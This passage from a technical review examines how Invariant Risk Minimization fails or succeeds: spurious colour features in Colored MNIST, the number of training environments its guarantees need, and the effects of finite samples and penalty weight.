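Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, gave Kamath and colleagues a short derivation that shows where the extra solution comes from. A predictor on two bits whose output changes sign when both bits do has the form $\Phi = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$. Let $a = 0.8$ be the correlation between the digit bit and the label, and let $b_e$ be the correlation between the colour bit and the label in environment $e$, which is 0.6 or 0.5 in training. The scalar constraint becomes

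$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab_e\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1 + b_e\,w_2.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves $2a\,w_1w_2 = w_2$. There are two ways to satisfy this:

- If $w_2 = 0$, then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. These are the zero predictor and the invariant predictor.
- If $w_2 \neq 0$, dividing by it gives $w_1 = 1/(2a)$. Putting this value back into either equation gives $w_2^2 = (2a^2 - 1)/(4a^2)$, which has a positive and a negative root. With $a = 0.8$, the digit weight is 0.625 and the colour weight is $0.331$ or $-0.331$.

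The positive sign gives the scalar-IRM predictor, since $0.625 + 0.331 = 0.956$ and $0.625 - 0.331 = 0.294$. The curves now meet at four points, instead of two as the ellipses did in the three-variable regression.

The extra points exist only if $a^2 > \frac{1}{2}$, which means label noise is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST, the benchmark that made IRM known, has label noise of 0.25, so its two-bit version has no such points and scalar IRM agrees with exact IRM there.

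The failure also occurs with the logistic loss. With label noise of 0.05 and colour noise of 0.1 and 0.2, the invariant predictor outputs $\pm 2.94$, while another solution outputs $\pm 4.98$ when the bits agree and $\pm 0.90$ when they disagree. That solution has the lower loss whenever the colour noise is below 0.25. Kamath and colleagues find similar cases for any label noise below 0.077. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* reports the same pattern in a regression on angles, where the stable feature's correlation with the label is 0.75. The equations are the same with $a = 0.75$, and one of the non-invariant solutions again has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

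The correlation $b_e$ does not appear in any of the four solutions, so a predictor that satisfies the constraint at two levels of colour noise satisfies it at every level. Kamath and colleagues prove this for all predictors on the two bits. The derivative inside the penalty has the form $F + \beta_e G$, where $\beta_e$ is the colour noise and $F$ and $G$ depend only on the predictor. If this expression is zero for two values of $\beta_e$, both $F$ and $G$ are zero. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, therefore removes no predictors from the feasible set.

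Exact IRM also needs only two environments here, but it finds the right set. Kamath and colleagues computed the mean label for each of the 15 non-empty subsets of the four inputs. The only invariant representations were those that keep the digit and those that lead to an output of zero.

New environments can still change which of the four solutions has the lowest training risk. The invariant predictor has a loss of 0.18 in every environment. The spurious solution has a loss of $0.25 - 0.165\,b_e$, so its average loss is lower as long as the average colour noise is below about 0.288. Adding any number of environments with colour noise below 0.28 therefore doesn't change which solution scalar IRM selects. Adding a third environment with colour noise of 0.5 would raise the average to 0.317, and scalar IRM would then select the invariant predictor. If the average rose above about 0.71, it would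 select the remaining solution, which uses colour in reverse. The result thus depends on the mix of training environments, which IRM was meant to avoid.

### Why a larger penalty weight makes matters worse

With $\lambda = 0$, IRMv1 is ordinary ERM, and as $\lambda$ grows its solution approaches that of scalar IRM. Kamath and colleagues traced the path between the two and found that reliance on colour increases along the way. Minimising the objective for a few values of $\lambda$ gives the following:

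| $\lambda$ | Weight on digit | Weight on colour | Loss at colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.671 | 0.275 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.632 | 0.323 | 0.374 |
| No upper limit (scalar IRM) | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.382 |

To see why, write the derivative inside the penalty as

$$\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2 - a\,w_1\right) + b_e\,w_2\left(2a\,w_1 - 1\right).$$

Only the second term differs between environments. It vanishes if the colour weight $w_2$ is zero, as intended, but also if the digit weight $w_1$ is 0.625. Starting from ERM's digit weight of 0.692, a small cut removes the difference and raises training risk much less than giving up colour would. The first term must also be zero, which requires a colour weight of 0.331 when the digit weight is 0.625, so the penalty pushes the colour weight up.

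Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, make a related point by treating the average training risk and the penalty as separate objectives. Their example has the same label noise, with colour noise of 0.11 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. The invariant and spurious predictors both have zero penalty, but the spurious one has a lower average training loss (0.169 against 0.18), so no choice of $\lambda$ can make the invariant predictor minimise the weighted sum of the two objectives. Chen and colleagues also claim this when the risks of the two environments count as separate objectives, but that does not follow, because the spurious predictor's loss at colour noise 0.4 is 0.217, which is worse than the invariant predictor's loss in that environment.

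### What goes wrong when the head is restricted

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* offers a general diagnosis. Exact IRM requires, for every output $h$ and every environment $e$,

$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi = h] = \sigma(h),$$

where $\sigma(h)$ is $h$ itself for squared loss and $\tanh(h/2)$ for the logistic loss with labels $-1$ and $+1$. The constraint never compares two environments directly. Their mean labels agree only because each has to equal the same $\sigma(h)$, which does not depend on the environment.

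With a scalar head, the condition shrinks to

$$\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\,\sigma(\Phi)].$$

The right-hand side is now an average over the outputs that occur in environment $e$, and it changes when their frequencies change. In the two-bit example it is 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other. The left-hand side changes by the same amount, so the constraint holds although nothing has stayed fixed between the environments. (The paper's own proposal is to require $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$ to be equal across environments.)

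The same argument applies to a head built from any fixed list of functions, because each function adds another condition with an environment-dependent average on the right-hand side. The paper's conclusion from this, that IRM with a restricted head guarantees no meaningful form of invariance, is too strong as a general statement, because extra conditions can rule out non-invariant predictors when the outputs take only a few values. If the head could also add a multiple of $\Phi^3$, the errors at the stronger and weaker outputs would have to cancel under two different weightings, which is possible only if both errors are zero. Among predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, only the zero predictor and the invariant predictor would remain. For a network with continuous outputs, no short list of functions gives the same assurance, but how far a passing predictor can be from invariance depends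 on the head and the data.

### Whether the training risk removes the bad solutions

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that, with a linear head, a non-invariant predictor could have a penalty of zero. They gave the example of a representation that maps every input to zero. Every linear head is optimal on it because they all output zero, but zero is not the best constant prediction unless the mean label is zero. They argued that minimising the training risk would rule out this predictor and, more generally, would shape the representation until the fixed head was optimal among all heads, linear or not. They left open whether minimising both terms of the objective would rule out every non-invariant predictor.

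The reply that training risk rules out the non-invariant predictors holds for the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST, where the only other predictor that passes the test is the zero predictor, which has a higher loss than the invariant one. The reply fails when label noise is 0.1. The spurious solution then has an average training loss of 0.159, compared with 0.18 for the invariant predictor, so minimising the training risk favours the spurious solution.

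The general argument fails because the risk is a sum over environments. Minimising it makes each output match the mean label in the pooled data, so the fixed head becomes optimal among all heads for the pooled data, but not necessarily for any single environment. In the two-bit example, ERM already meets this pooled condition while using colour. Colour improves prediction in both training environments, so using it lowers the risk, and only the penalty could have excluded it. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested that nonlinear heads should allow IRM to reject more non-invariant predictors, and the two-bit example supports this.

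### The same noise levels in neural networks

Kamath and colleagues next trained networks on Colored MNIST images with squared loss. They used the fully connected architecture of Arjovsky and colleagues, drew hyperparameters at random from the same ranges, and ran each method 100 times. They compared the whole spread of results instead of picking the best run by its test performance.

At the original noise levels, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, although it did not reach the loss of the best invariant predictor. With label noise of 0.1 and colour noise of 0.2 and 0.25, the two methods had about the same test loss, and for each, the run with the best training objective did about as well as always predicting zero. IRMv1 therefore did not do worse than ERM in these runs, although the two-bit calculation predicts that an exact solution would.

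They then tried a network that processes the two features separately. One branch reduces the greyscale image to a single number, another assigns a number to the colour, and a layer of eight units combines them. IRMv1's disadvantage against ERM was more apparent with this network, and clearest when they also swapped the features' roles, making colour stable and the digit spurious. With the logistic loss, the failure was generally harder to see, but it was again more visible when colour was the stable feature.

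Kamath and colleagues point out that real training uses finite samples, may miss the global minimum and may involve a network that cannot classify every digit. Such classification errors could account for much of the pattern. If a network assigns a digit to the wrong group 2% of the time, the effective label noise rises from 0.1 to about 0.116. In the two-bit model, scalar IRM and ERM then have almost the same test loss, about 0.36, and with more errors scalar IRM does better than ERM. The greyscale networks of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 73% accuracy where perfect recognition would give 75%, which implies that they put about 4% of digits in the wrong group. A network can identify colours without error, so swapping the roles of digit and colour keeps the label noise at 0.1, and the predicted failure was easiest to see in that setting. This is only a rough model of a network, and it does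 not explain why the selected runs had losses near 0.5.

Accuracy would not have revealed the difference in any case. The outputs of all the non-zero predictors in the first table have the same sign as the digit bit, so each predictor is right 90% of the time in every environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* shows that this holds whenever the digit weight is larger than the absolute value of the colour weight, and it recommends reporting risk as well as accuracy.

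The paper's own image experiments include such a case, with colour noise of 0 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. A version of IRMv1 that adjusts its penalty during training looks nearly invariant by accuracy, with 93% in training and 91% at test, but its risk rose from 0.17 to 0.47. ERM did worse on both measures at test, with 80% accuracy and a risk of 0.73, so in this setting IRMv1 reduced the reliance on colour without removing it. The paper gives the label noise as 0.1, but a network that relied on the digit could then reach at most 90% accuracy at test, so the true figure was probably closer to 0.05.

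### Choosing wrongly between two invariant predictors

Exact IRM would avoid all of the failures above, but Kamath and colleagues give a separate example in which it also makes the wrong choice. There are two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to $-1$, 0 or 1, and a label of $-1$ or $+1$. In every environment $X_1$ takes its three values equally often. The distribution of $X_2$ depends on a number $\theta$ between $-\frac{1}{6}$ and $\frac{1}{3}$:

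$$P(X_2 = -1) = P(X_2 = 1) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \theta, \qquad P(X_2 = 0) = \tfrac{1}{3} + 2\theta$$

The mean label given both features is $0.3(X_1 + X_2)$ plus a correction that changes with $\theta$. Kamath and colleagues chose the correction so that it averages to zero given either feature alone. The mean label is therefore $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ for every value of $\theta$, so both are truly invariant predictors. No invariant predictor uses both features, because the correction then varies between environments. A computer search over all 511 possible groups of inputs confirmed this.

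The two predictors have different losses:

$$R(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$$

If $\theta$ is negative in every training environment, $0.3X_2$ has the lower training risk and exact IRM selects it. At $\theta = -0.1$, for example, its loss is 0.461. As $\theta$ approaches $\frac{1}{3}$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss of $0.3X_2$ rises towards 0.5, the loss of always predicting zero. The other predictor's loss stays at 0.47, so it has the lower out-of-distribution risk.

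In this example, the relation between $X_2$ and the label is the same in every environment, but how often $X_2$ helps predict the label varies, and the IRM constraint does not limit this. Adding training environments would not fix the problem, because almost any two yield the same set of invariant predictors as the whole family of environments. Toyota and Fukumizu's optimality theorem also assumes that these sets match, so its other conditions must exclude cases like this one.

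Matching the full distribution of the label given the representation would not help either, since the label is binary. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of the label and the representation to match would work, since every admissible predictor would then have the same loss in all environments. They consider this too strict for many problems, because no representation can satisfy it if a label is more common in one environment than in another.

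## How many training environments the guarantee needs

In the three-valued example of Kamath and colleagues, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant predictor, but in other problems a few environments may not be enough. A predictor can then be invariant across the training environments and still rely on features that change in other environments, as in the regression whose two environments both had $\sigma^2 = 10$. The number of environments needed to prevent this depends on how many spurious features there are, whether they change independently, and which kinds of representation the model can learn.

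### The count for linear representations

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression. The label depends on hidden stable variables $Z_1$, and the inputs are a linear mixture of these and other variables $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = \gamma^\top Z_1^e + \varepsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

The noise $\varepsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$. $Z_2^e$ may correlate with both in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from $X$, so some coefficient vector $v^*$ predicts $\gamma^\top Z_1$ exactly.

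Let $d$ be the number of inputs and let the representation be a matrix $\Phi$ of rank $r$, which keeps $r$ independent directions of the input and discards $d - r$. Their Theorem 9 states that if a head is optimal on $\Phi$ in every training environment, the resulting predictor is invariant across all environments, provided that the training environments lie in "linear general position". This requires more than

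$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

environments, and they must also differ enough from one another.

The proof shows what "enough" means. Suppose the coefficients $v = \Phi^\top w$ are optimal in every training environment but differ from $v^*$. The normal equations then become $\Phi q_e = 0$, with

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}\left[X^eX^{e\top}\right](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[X^e\varepsilon^e\right].$$

Every $q_e$ must therefore lie among the directions that $\Phi$ discards, which span only $d - r$ dimensions. But if $v \neq v^*$, general position means that the vectors $q_e$ span more than $d - r$ dimensions. This is a contradiction, so $v$ must equal $v^*$.

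For $d = 100$ inputs, the formula gives these counts:

| Rank $r$ | $d - r + d/r$ | Fewest environments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 199 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
| 50 | 52 | 53 |

The guarantee needs fewer environments when $\Phi$ has a higher rank, because $\Phi$ then discards fewer directions. But $\Phi$ has to discard the spurious features, which limits its rank. If 90 of the 100 dimensions are spurious and all 90 vary, the rank can be at most 10.

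The number of environments needed grows with the number of input values, so it becomes impractical for large inputs. The Colored MNIST images have 392 input values (14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels), so a representation that kept half of the dimensions would need 199 environments, but the benchmark has two. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and would need more than 75,000. An environment may be a hospital or a country, so collecting even a few dozen can be difficult. The theorem covers only linear representations, so these figures are just a guide to scale.

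### Why three environments can do the work of thirteen

Arjovsky and colleagues call the number of environments their theorem requires pessimistic and note that two are often enough. They tested IRMv1 on a larger version of the three-variable regression, with ten causes and ten effects of the label as inputs. With $d = 20$ and $r = 10$, the theorem would require 13 environments, but they used three. They report that IRMv1 estimated the coefficients more accurately than ERM and the older causal procedure in all eight variants.

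The structure of the data explains this, at least in the variants that most resemble the original regression. There the environments differ only in a noise scale $e$, and the scalar IRM constraint has the form

$$e^2\,Q(v) + \|v_2\|^2 = 0,$$

where $v_2$ holds the ten coefficients on the effects and $Q$ is the same quadratic function in every environment. As in the three-variable regression, two different values of $e$ force the last term to be zero. Here that term is a sum of ten squares, so two environments remove all ten spurious coefficients at once.

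These environments are not in general position. The vectors $q_e$ span at most two dimensions no matter how many values $e$ takes, and general position would require more than ten. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost every choice of input covariances satisfies general position, but environments that differ in a single number are among the exceptions. General position is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and two environments can be enough if all the spurious relations change together.

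### One environment for each spurious dimension

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification problem where the spurious features can change independently. The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Given the label, there are $d_c$ stable features $z_c$ and $d_s$ spurious features $z_s$, all Gaussian:

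$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\; \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_s \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\; \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_s)$$

Only the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the spurious features vary between environments. The model observes only $x$, but could in principle recover both sets of features from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from the objective.

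For linear $f$ and linear representations, they find that with more than $d_s$ environments, every feasible predictor with a non-zero head ignores the spurious features, and exact IRM selects the best predictor based on the stable ones. If there are $d_s$ or fewer environments and the means are linearly independent, some feasible predictor uses spurious features and has a lower training risk.

To construct this predictor, they look for a vector $p$ of length 1 such that, in every training environment,

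$$p^\top \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\,\tilde{\mu}$$

for some fixed number $\tilde{\mu}$. This is one linear equation per environment in $d_s$ unknowns, so it has a solution when there are at most $d_s$ environments. The combined feature $p^\top z_s$ has mean $y\,\sigma_e^2\tilde{\mu}$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best coefficient for separating two Gaussians with opposite means is twice the mean divided by the variance, which here is $2\tilde{\mu}$. The variance cancels, so one head is optimal in every training environment even though the feature's distribution changes.

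A small example shows how convincing such a predictor can look. It has one stable feature with mean 1 and two spurious features, all with variance 1, and the labels are equally common. The spurious means are $(2, 1)$ in one training environment and $(1, 2)$ in the other. The sum of the two spurious features has mean 3 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best coefficient is 3 in both.

| Log-odds used by the predictor | Accuracy, means $(2,1)$ | Accuracy, means $(1,2)$ | Accuracy, means $(-2,-1)$ |
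|---|---|---|---|
| $2z_c$ | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| $3(z_{s1} + z_{s2})$ | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| $2z_c + 3(z_{s1} + z_{s2})$ | 99% | 99% | 7% |

All three predictors satisfy the exact IRM constraint on the training environments. The last has the lowest risk, so exact IRM selects it over the other two, but it is wrong 93% of the time when the spurious correlations reverse. A third training environment with means $(2, -1)$ would rule it out, because the best coefficient for the sum in that environment is 1. With equal variances, a combination of spurious features satisfies the constraint only if every environment's mean has the same projection onto it. Two points in a plane always lie on a common line, so such a combination exists for two environments but usually not for three.

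Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a condition under which a predictor that uses only spurious features beats the best stable predictor, as in the second row. Given a weak condition on class balance, this happens in every environment where $\sigma_e\tilde{\mu} > \|\mu_c\|/\sigma_c$. Adding environments can only lower $\tilde{\mu}$, but in simulations with unit variances the condition held until there were about $d_s - d_c$ environments, which would be about 80 with 90 spurious and 10 stable features.

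Their threshold needs a small correction when the variances differ. The proof assumes that a ratio computed from the means and variances differs between at least two environments. With exactly $d_s + 1$ environments, the means satisfy only one linear relation, which makes the ratio the same in every environment, so the assumption can never hold.

Having more environments than spurious dimensions is not always enough. Suppose there is one stable feature, with mean and variance 1, and one spurious feature, with mean and variance 1 in one environment, and mean 1.5 and variance 2 in the other. The output $2.41z_c + z_s$ then has mean 3.41 and variance 6.83 in the first environment, and mean 3.91 and variance 7.83 in the second. Its variance is twice its mean in both, so a head of 1 is optimal in both. This output is correct 90% and 92% of the time, against 84% for the stable feature alone, so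 exact IRM would select it. In general, $d_s + 2$ environments are needed for $d_s$ spurious dimensions, but $d_s + 1$ are enough if the variances are equal.

For 100 dimensions with 90 spurious, this gives 91 or 92 environments, compared with 101 from Theorem 9. For 50 spurious dimensions it gives 51 or 52, compared with 53. The difference is much larger when a few hidden features generate a high-dimensional input such as an image, because the count from Rosenfeld and colleagues depends on the number of spurious features, not the number of pixels. They also criticise Theorem 9 because nothing in the IRM objective determines the rank $r$, and because the theorem does not describe what happens when there are too few environments.

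They checked the threshold by training with IRM on simulated data with three stable and six spurious features. A predictor could reach 71.9% accuracy using the stable features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as their correlations held. With six or fewer training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when they reversed these correlations at test, apart from an occasional success at six. With more than six, it came close to the best stable predictor. But training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

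### Invariant only near the training data

With linear representations, each new environment removes some of the wrong predictors. Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to extend this argument to nonlinear representations but could not formulate a suitable version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that the approach itself fails for nonlinear representations, because they can behave differently in different regions of the input space.

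They construct a representation that checks how close the spurious features are to the training data:

$$\Phi(x) = \begin{cases} (z_c,\, 0) & \text{if } z_s \text{ is within a set distance of } \mu_e \text{ or } -\mu_e \text{ for some training environment } e \\ (z_c,\, z_s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The head is the one ERM would learn on all the features, including the weights on $z_s$. Near the training data, the predictor sets the spurious features to zero and is identical to the best stable predictor, but everywhere else it is identical to the ERM predictor.

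With 100 spurious features of unit variance, a typical training example lies about 10 from the mean of its class. If the set distance is 14.1, the theorem's bound implies that fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside the region. If $p$ is the fraction outside, the penalty (the squared gradient with respect to the whole head, as in IRMv0) is at most of order $p^2$ times a factor that grows with the number of spurious features and the size of their means. The penalty is therefore extremely small, though usually not exactly zero.

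Suppose a test environment has a mean at distance 20 from every $\mu_e$ and $-\mu_e$. The nearest edge of each ball is almost six standard deviations from that mean, so practically every test example falls outside the region and receives the ERM prediction. If the spurious correlations are also reversed and strong enough, the predictor is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples.

The general theorem requires the test mean to lie at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon} + \delta)\sqrt{d_s}$ noise standard deviations from each training mean and its negative, where $\epsilon > 1$ sets the size of the balls and $\delta > 0$ is the extra margin. This requirement is less extreme than it sounds because, if the means come from a Gaussian distribution, the means of two environments are already a distance of order $\sqrt{d_s}$ apart.

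Kamath and colleagues say that the environments in this example barely overlap, so the representation can memorise the training environments. The example depends on a gap between the test environment and the training environments, but the training environments may overlap with one another. The result about reversed correlations even assumes that they are similar enough for ERM's weights on the spurious features to work reasonably well in each.

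Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM "fundamentally does not improve over ERM" in this setting. This goes further than their theorem, which shows that a bad predictor with almost no penalty exists. The best stable predictor has no penalty, and the theorem does not show which of the two gradient descent would find. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the bad predictor will often have the lower objective, because using spurious features, as ERM does, can reduce the risk on the few training examples outside the region.

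The same construction would defeat any method that evaluates a predictor only on training data and allows every possible function, because such a method cannot constrain the function where there is no data. A guarantee for distant environments therefore needs an assumption about the function, such as linearity. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge this in the dialogue that ends their paper.

### Conditions under which few environments are enough

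In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, any two environments give the same feasible set as the whole family. Kamath and colleagues extend this result for exact IRM to other problems with finitely many possible inputs and labels. They assume that a parameter $\theta$ describes each environment and that the probability of each input and label is an analytic function of $\theta$, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. Under these assumptions, almost any two training environments have exactly the same invariant predictors as the whole family.

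The argument is that, for a given representation, the mean label at each of its values is also an analytic function of $\theta$. If this function is not constant, two randomly chosen values of $\theta$ almost never give the same mean. A representation can group finitely many inputs in only finitely many ways, so almost any two environments are enough to detect every representation that is not invariant.

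Continuity alone is not enough for the guarantee. Suppose colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time for every $\theta$ below $\frac{1}{4}$, and more often as $\theta$ rises above that. Colour would then look stable even across infinitely many training environments with $\theta < \frac{1}{4}$. Requiring the function to be analytic rules out this case, because an analytic function cannot stay constant over an interval and then change.

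This result is consistent with the threshold of Rosenfeld and colleagues because their features are continuous. Continuous features allow infinitely many representations, including one constructed, like the vector $p$, to fit whichever training environments are available. The proof by Kamath and colleagues requires a continuum of training environments when the input space is infinite. For scalar IRM, it requires a continuum even when the input space is finite.

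The set of possible digital images is finite, so two environments could be enough for exact IRM. But the result puts no lower limit on how much a non-invariant representation's mean labels differ between the two environments, so the difference may be too small to detect in practice.

Toyota and Fukumizu ask when exact IRM minimises out-of-distribution risk, without assuming linear or Gaussian data. They split the inputs into two blocks, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and consider every distribution in which the label depends on $X_1$ in one fixed way. For squared loss, every solution of their IRM problem minimises the out-of-distribution risk under four conditions:

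- The representations that are invariant across the training environments are exactly those that are invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover the whole range of $X_1$.
- The representation has more dimensions than $X_1$.
- The probability density of the label given $X_1$ is continuous.

For classification with cross-entropy, they replace the condition on the density with a requirement that at least two labels are possible at every value of $X_1$.

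The proof works because the set of environments includes every possible relation between $X_2$ and the label, so only functions of $X_1$ can be invariant across the whole set. The theorem does not conflict with the three-valued example of Kamath and colleagues, in which exact IRM could choose the wrong feature, because that feature is invariant across their training environments but not across this larger set. The two sets of environments therefore have different invariant representations.

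The requirement that they match is the hardest to meet. Toyota and Fukumizu state that no sufficient condition for it is known in their setting, so the theorem assumes there are enough environments without establishing how many are needed. The other requirements are easier to meet. For instance, a practitioner can choose a large representation, although the single-number representation in IRMv1 for regression is too small.

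### Overlapping ranges and the information bottleneck

The range of feature values seen in training can matter even when there are enough environments. Suppose a stable feature $z_c$, equal to $-1$ or $+1$, determines the label completely, and a spurious feature $z_s$ stays between $-1$ and $1$ in training. The sign of $z_c + 0.5z_s$ then gives the correct label for every training example. No other head can make fewer mistakes, so an invariance test based on classification errors cannot reject this rule. If $z_s$ reaches $-3$ at test, the rule fails for examples with $z_c = 1$. The rule would remain correct if the test values stayed within the training range, a condition known as support overlap.

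*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proposes adding an information bottleneck to remove the need for this overlap in spurious features. The bottleneck favours representations that carry less information about the input. In the example above, the stable feature alone is enough for perfect accuracy, so the bottleneck favours dropping $z_s$. The paper applies it to both ERM and IRM and calls the resulting methods IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

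Which method works depends on whether the stable features contain all the information about the label that the spurious ones do. If they do, as in this example, IB-ERM and IB-IRM both succeed in linear classification. The paper's guarantee for plain ERM and IRM in this case requires the spurious features' ranges to overlap. If the spurious features add information, IRM and IB-IRM succeed. The paper therefore recommends IB-IRM when it is unclear which case applies.

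The guarantee still requires the stable features to be bounded, to separate the classes with a margin and to have overlapping ranges. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, consider the overlap assumption strong and show that the optimal solution can be reached without it. They also present two types of problem in which IRM and IB-IRM can both fail to learn the stable features. Their alternative method works even with a single environment, but it requires counterfactual inference, so it replaces additional environments with another kind of supervision.

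### What a larger dataset adds

A larger sample from the same environments gives a more precise estimate of each one, but the failures in the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues occur even with unlimited data. In the example with two spurious features, more data from the two training environments would not rule out the spurious predictor, because it is optimal in both and more accurate than the stable one.

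More data helps a little with coverage because a larger sample contains more unusual examples, but it is a slow way to expose a predictor that switches to spurious features away from the training data. In the case with 100 spurious features, finding one example outside the region where the predictor behaves well would take at least 270,000 examples on average. With 1,000 features and a region scaled to match, the upper bound on the fraction of examples outside it falls to about $10^{-54}$.

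Splitting a large dataset into more parts does not necessarily help either. As Arjovsky and colleagues note, random subsets all have the same distribution, so they add no new constraints. Splitting by an arbitrary variable can produce real differences, but it can also introduce spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation that IRM is meant to find. A larger dataset helps most when it includes new sources and records the source of each example. If 100 spurious features vary independently between hospitals, increasing the data from two hospitals from ten thousand records to ten million rules out no additional wrong linear predictors, but adding records from a third hospital would rule out some.

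## Finite samples, minibatches and the weight of the penalty

With too little data from each environment, an exact invariance constraint can rule out the right predictor. Every correlation measured in a finite sample is slightly off, including the stable ones, and the constraint can't distinguish this noise from a real difference between environments.

### Exact constraints on noisy data

Kamath and colleagues show the problem in the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. They take three environments in which exact IRM and scalar IRM both find the invariant predictor, which outputs $0.5$ or $-0.5$ depending on the digit. They then shift the noise levels slightly to mimic sampling error.

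| Label noise, colour noise | After the shift | Derivative in the penalty for the invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.1 | 0.245, 0.105 | −0.005 |
| 0.25, 0.2 | 0.255, 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 0.25, 0.3 | 0.251, 0.302 | 0.001 |

Scalar IRM returns the zero predictor on the shifted environments. Each environment gives one equation that the digit and colour weights must satisfy. Two of these equations can have a common solution close to the invariant predictor, but three usually share only the zero solution. Under exact IRM, even a constant predictor violates the constraints when the mean label differs between samples, so the feasible set is probably empty.

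The shifts are realistic. With $n$ examples, the standard error of a label-noise estimate near 0.25 is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75/n}$, which equals 0.005 for $n = 7{,}500$. Each of the two training environments of Colored MNIST has 25,000 images, which reduces the error only to 0.0027.

IRMv1 tolerates small violations, so it copes better as long as the penalty weight is moderate. Minimising its objective over predictors of the form $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, with the halved squared loss, gives these weights:

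| $\lambda$ | Original environments: digit, colour | Shifted environments: digit, colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.52, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.01 |
| 9,000 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.48, −0.02 |
| 10,000 | 0.50, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |

Kamath and colleagues found the same pattern, with similar results for small $\lambda$ and then an abrupt drop to zero. Near the invariant predictor, the shifted environments always leave a summed squared derivative of about 0.000035. Once $\lambda$ approaches 10,000, the resulting penalty is larger than the predictor's reduction in risk compared with always predicting zero.

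The right $\lambda$ depends on the sample size. For the invariant predictor, an example contributes $-0.25$ to the derivative if the digit agrees with the label and $0.75$ if it does not. These contributions have mean zero and variance $V = 0.1875$. Their average over $n$ examples has variance $V/n$, so sampling noise alone adds an expected penalty of $\lambda V/n$ in each environment. The invariant predictor's risk is 0.125 lower than the zero predictor's, and this expected penalty cancels that advantage when $\lambda = \tfrac{2}{3}n$, or about 16,700 for 25,000 images.

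$\lambda$ must grow more slowly than $n$ for the false penalty to vanish as data accumulates. But it must still grow, because a fixed $\lambda$ can leave some weight on the spurious feature even with unlimited data. Kamath and colleagues expect a suitable rate to recover the scalar IRM solution but do not derive one. In the three-variable regression, the remaining spurious weight shrinks slowly, roughly as $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so if $\lambda$ grows as $\sqrt{n}$, halving it takes 64 times as much data.

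Kamath and colleagues also suggest relaxing exact IRM, so that a head only has to come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible risk in each environment. They describe a practical implementation as an open problem.

### Sample complexity with slack in the constraint

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, put the slack into the scalar constraint instead. They admit every predictor whose squared derivative, averaged over the training environments, is at most $\varepsilon$, and select the one with the lowest risk. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate predictors, their general bound on the total number of examples is

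$$n > \max\left\{\frac{16L'^4}{\kappa^2},\; \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\right\}\log\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}.$$

Here $L$ and $L'$ are upper bounds on the loss and its derivative for a single example, $\nu$ is the excess risk allowed, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure. The gap $\kappa$ is the smallest difference between $\varepsilon$ and the penalty of any candidate. It matters because a small sampling error can move a predictor whose penalty is close to $\varepsilon$ to the wrong side. With this many examples, the sample constraint admits exactly the same predictors as the true one, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

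If some candidate has zero penalty, $\kappa$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the bound grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A useful $\varepsilon$ has to be small. In the two-bit version of the original Colored MNIST, the ERM predictor has a squared derivative of only 0.0018 in each training environment, so any larger $\varepsilon$ would admit it. With $\varepsilon$ this small, outputs between $-1$ and $1$, a million candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound exceeds a billion examples. This is a worst-case figure, more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for deciding how much data to collect.

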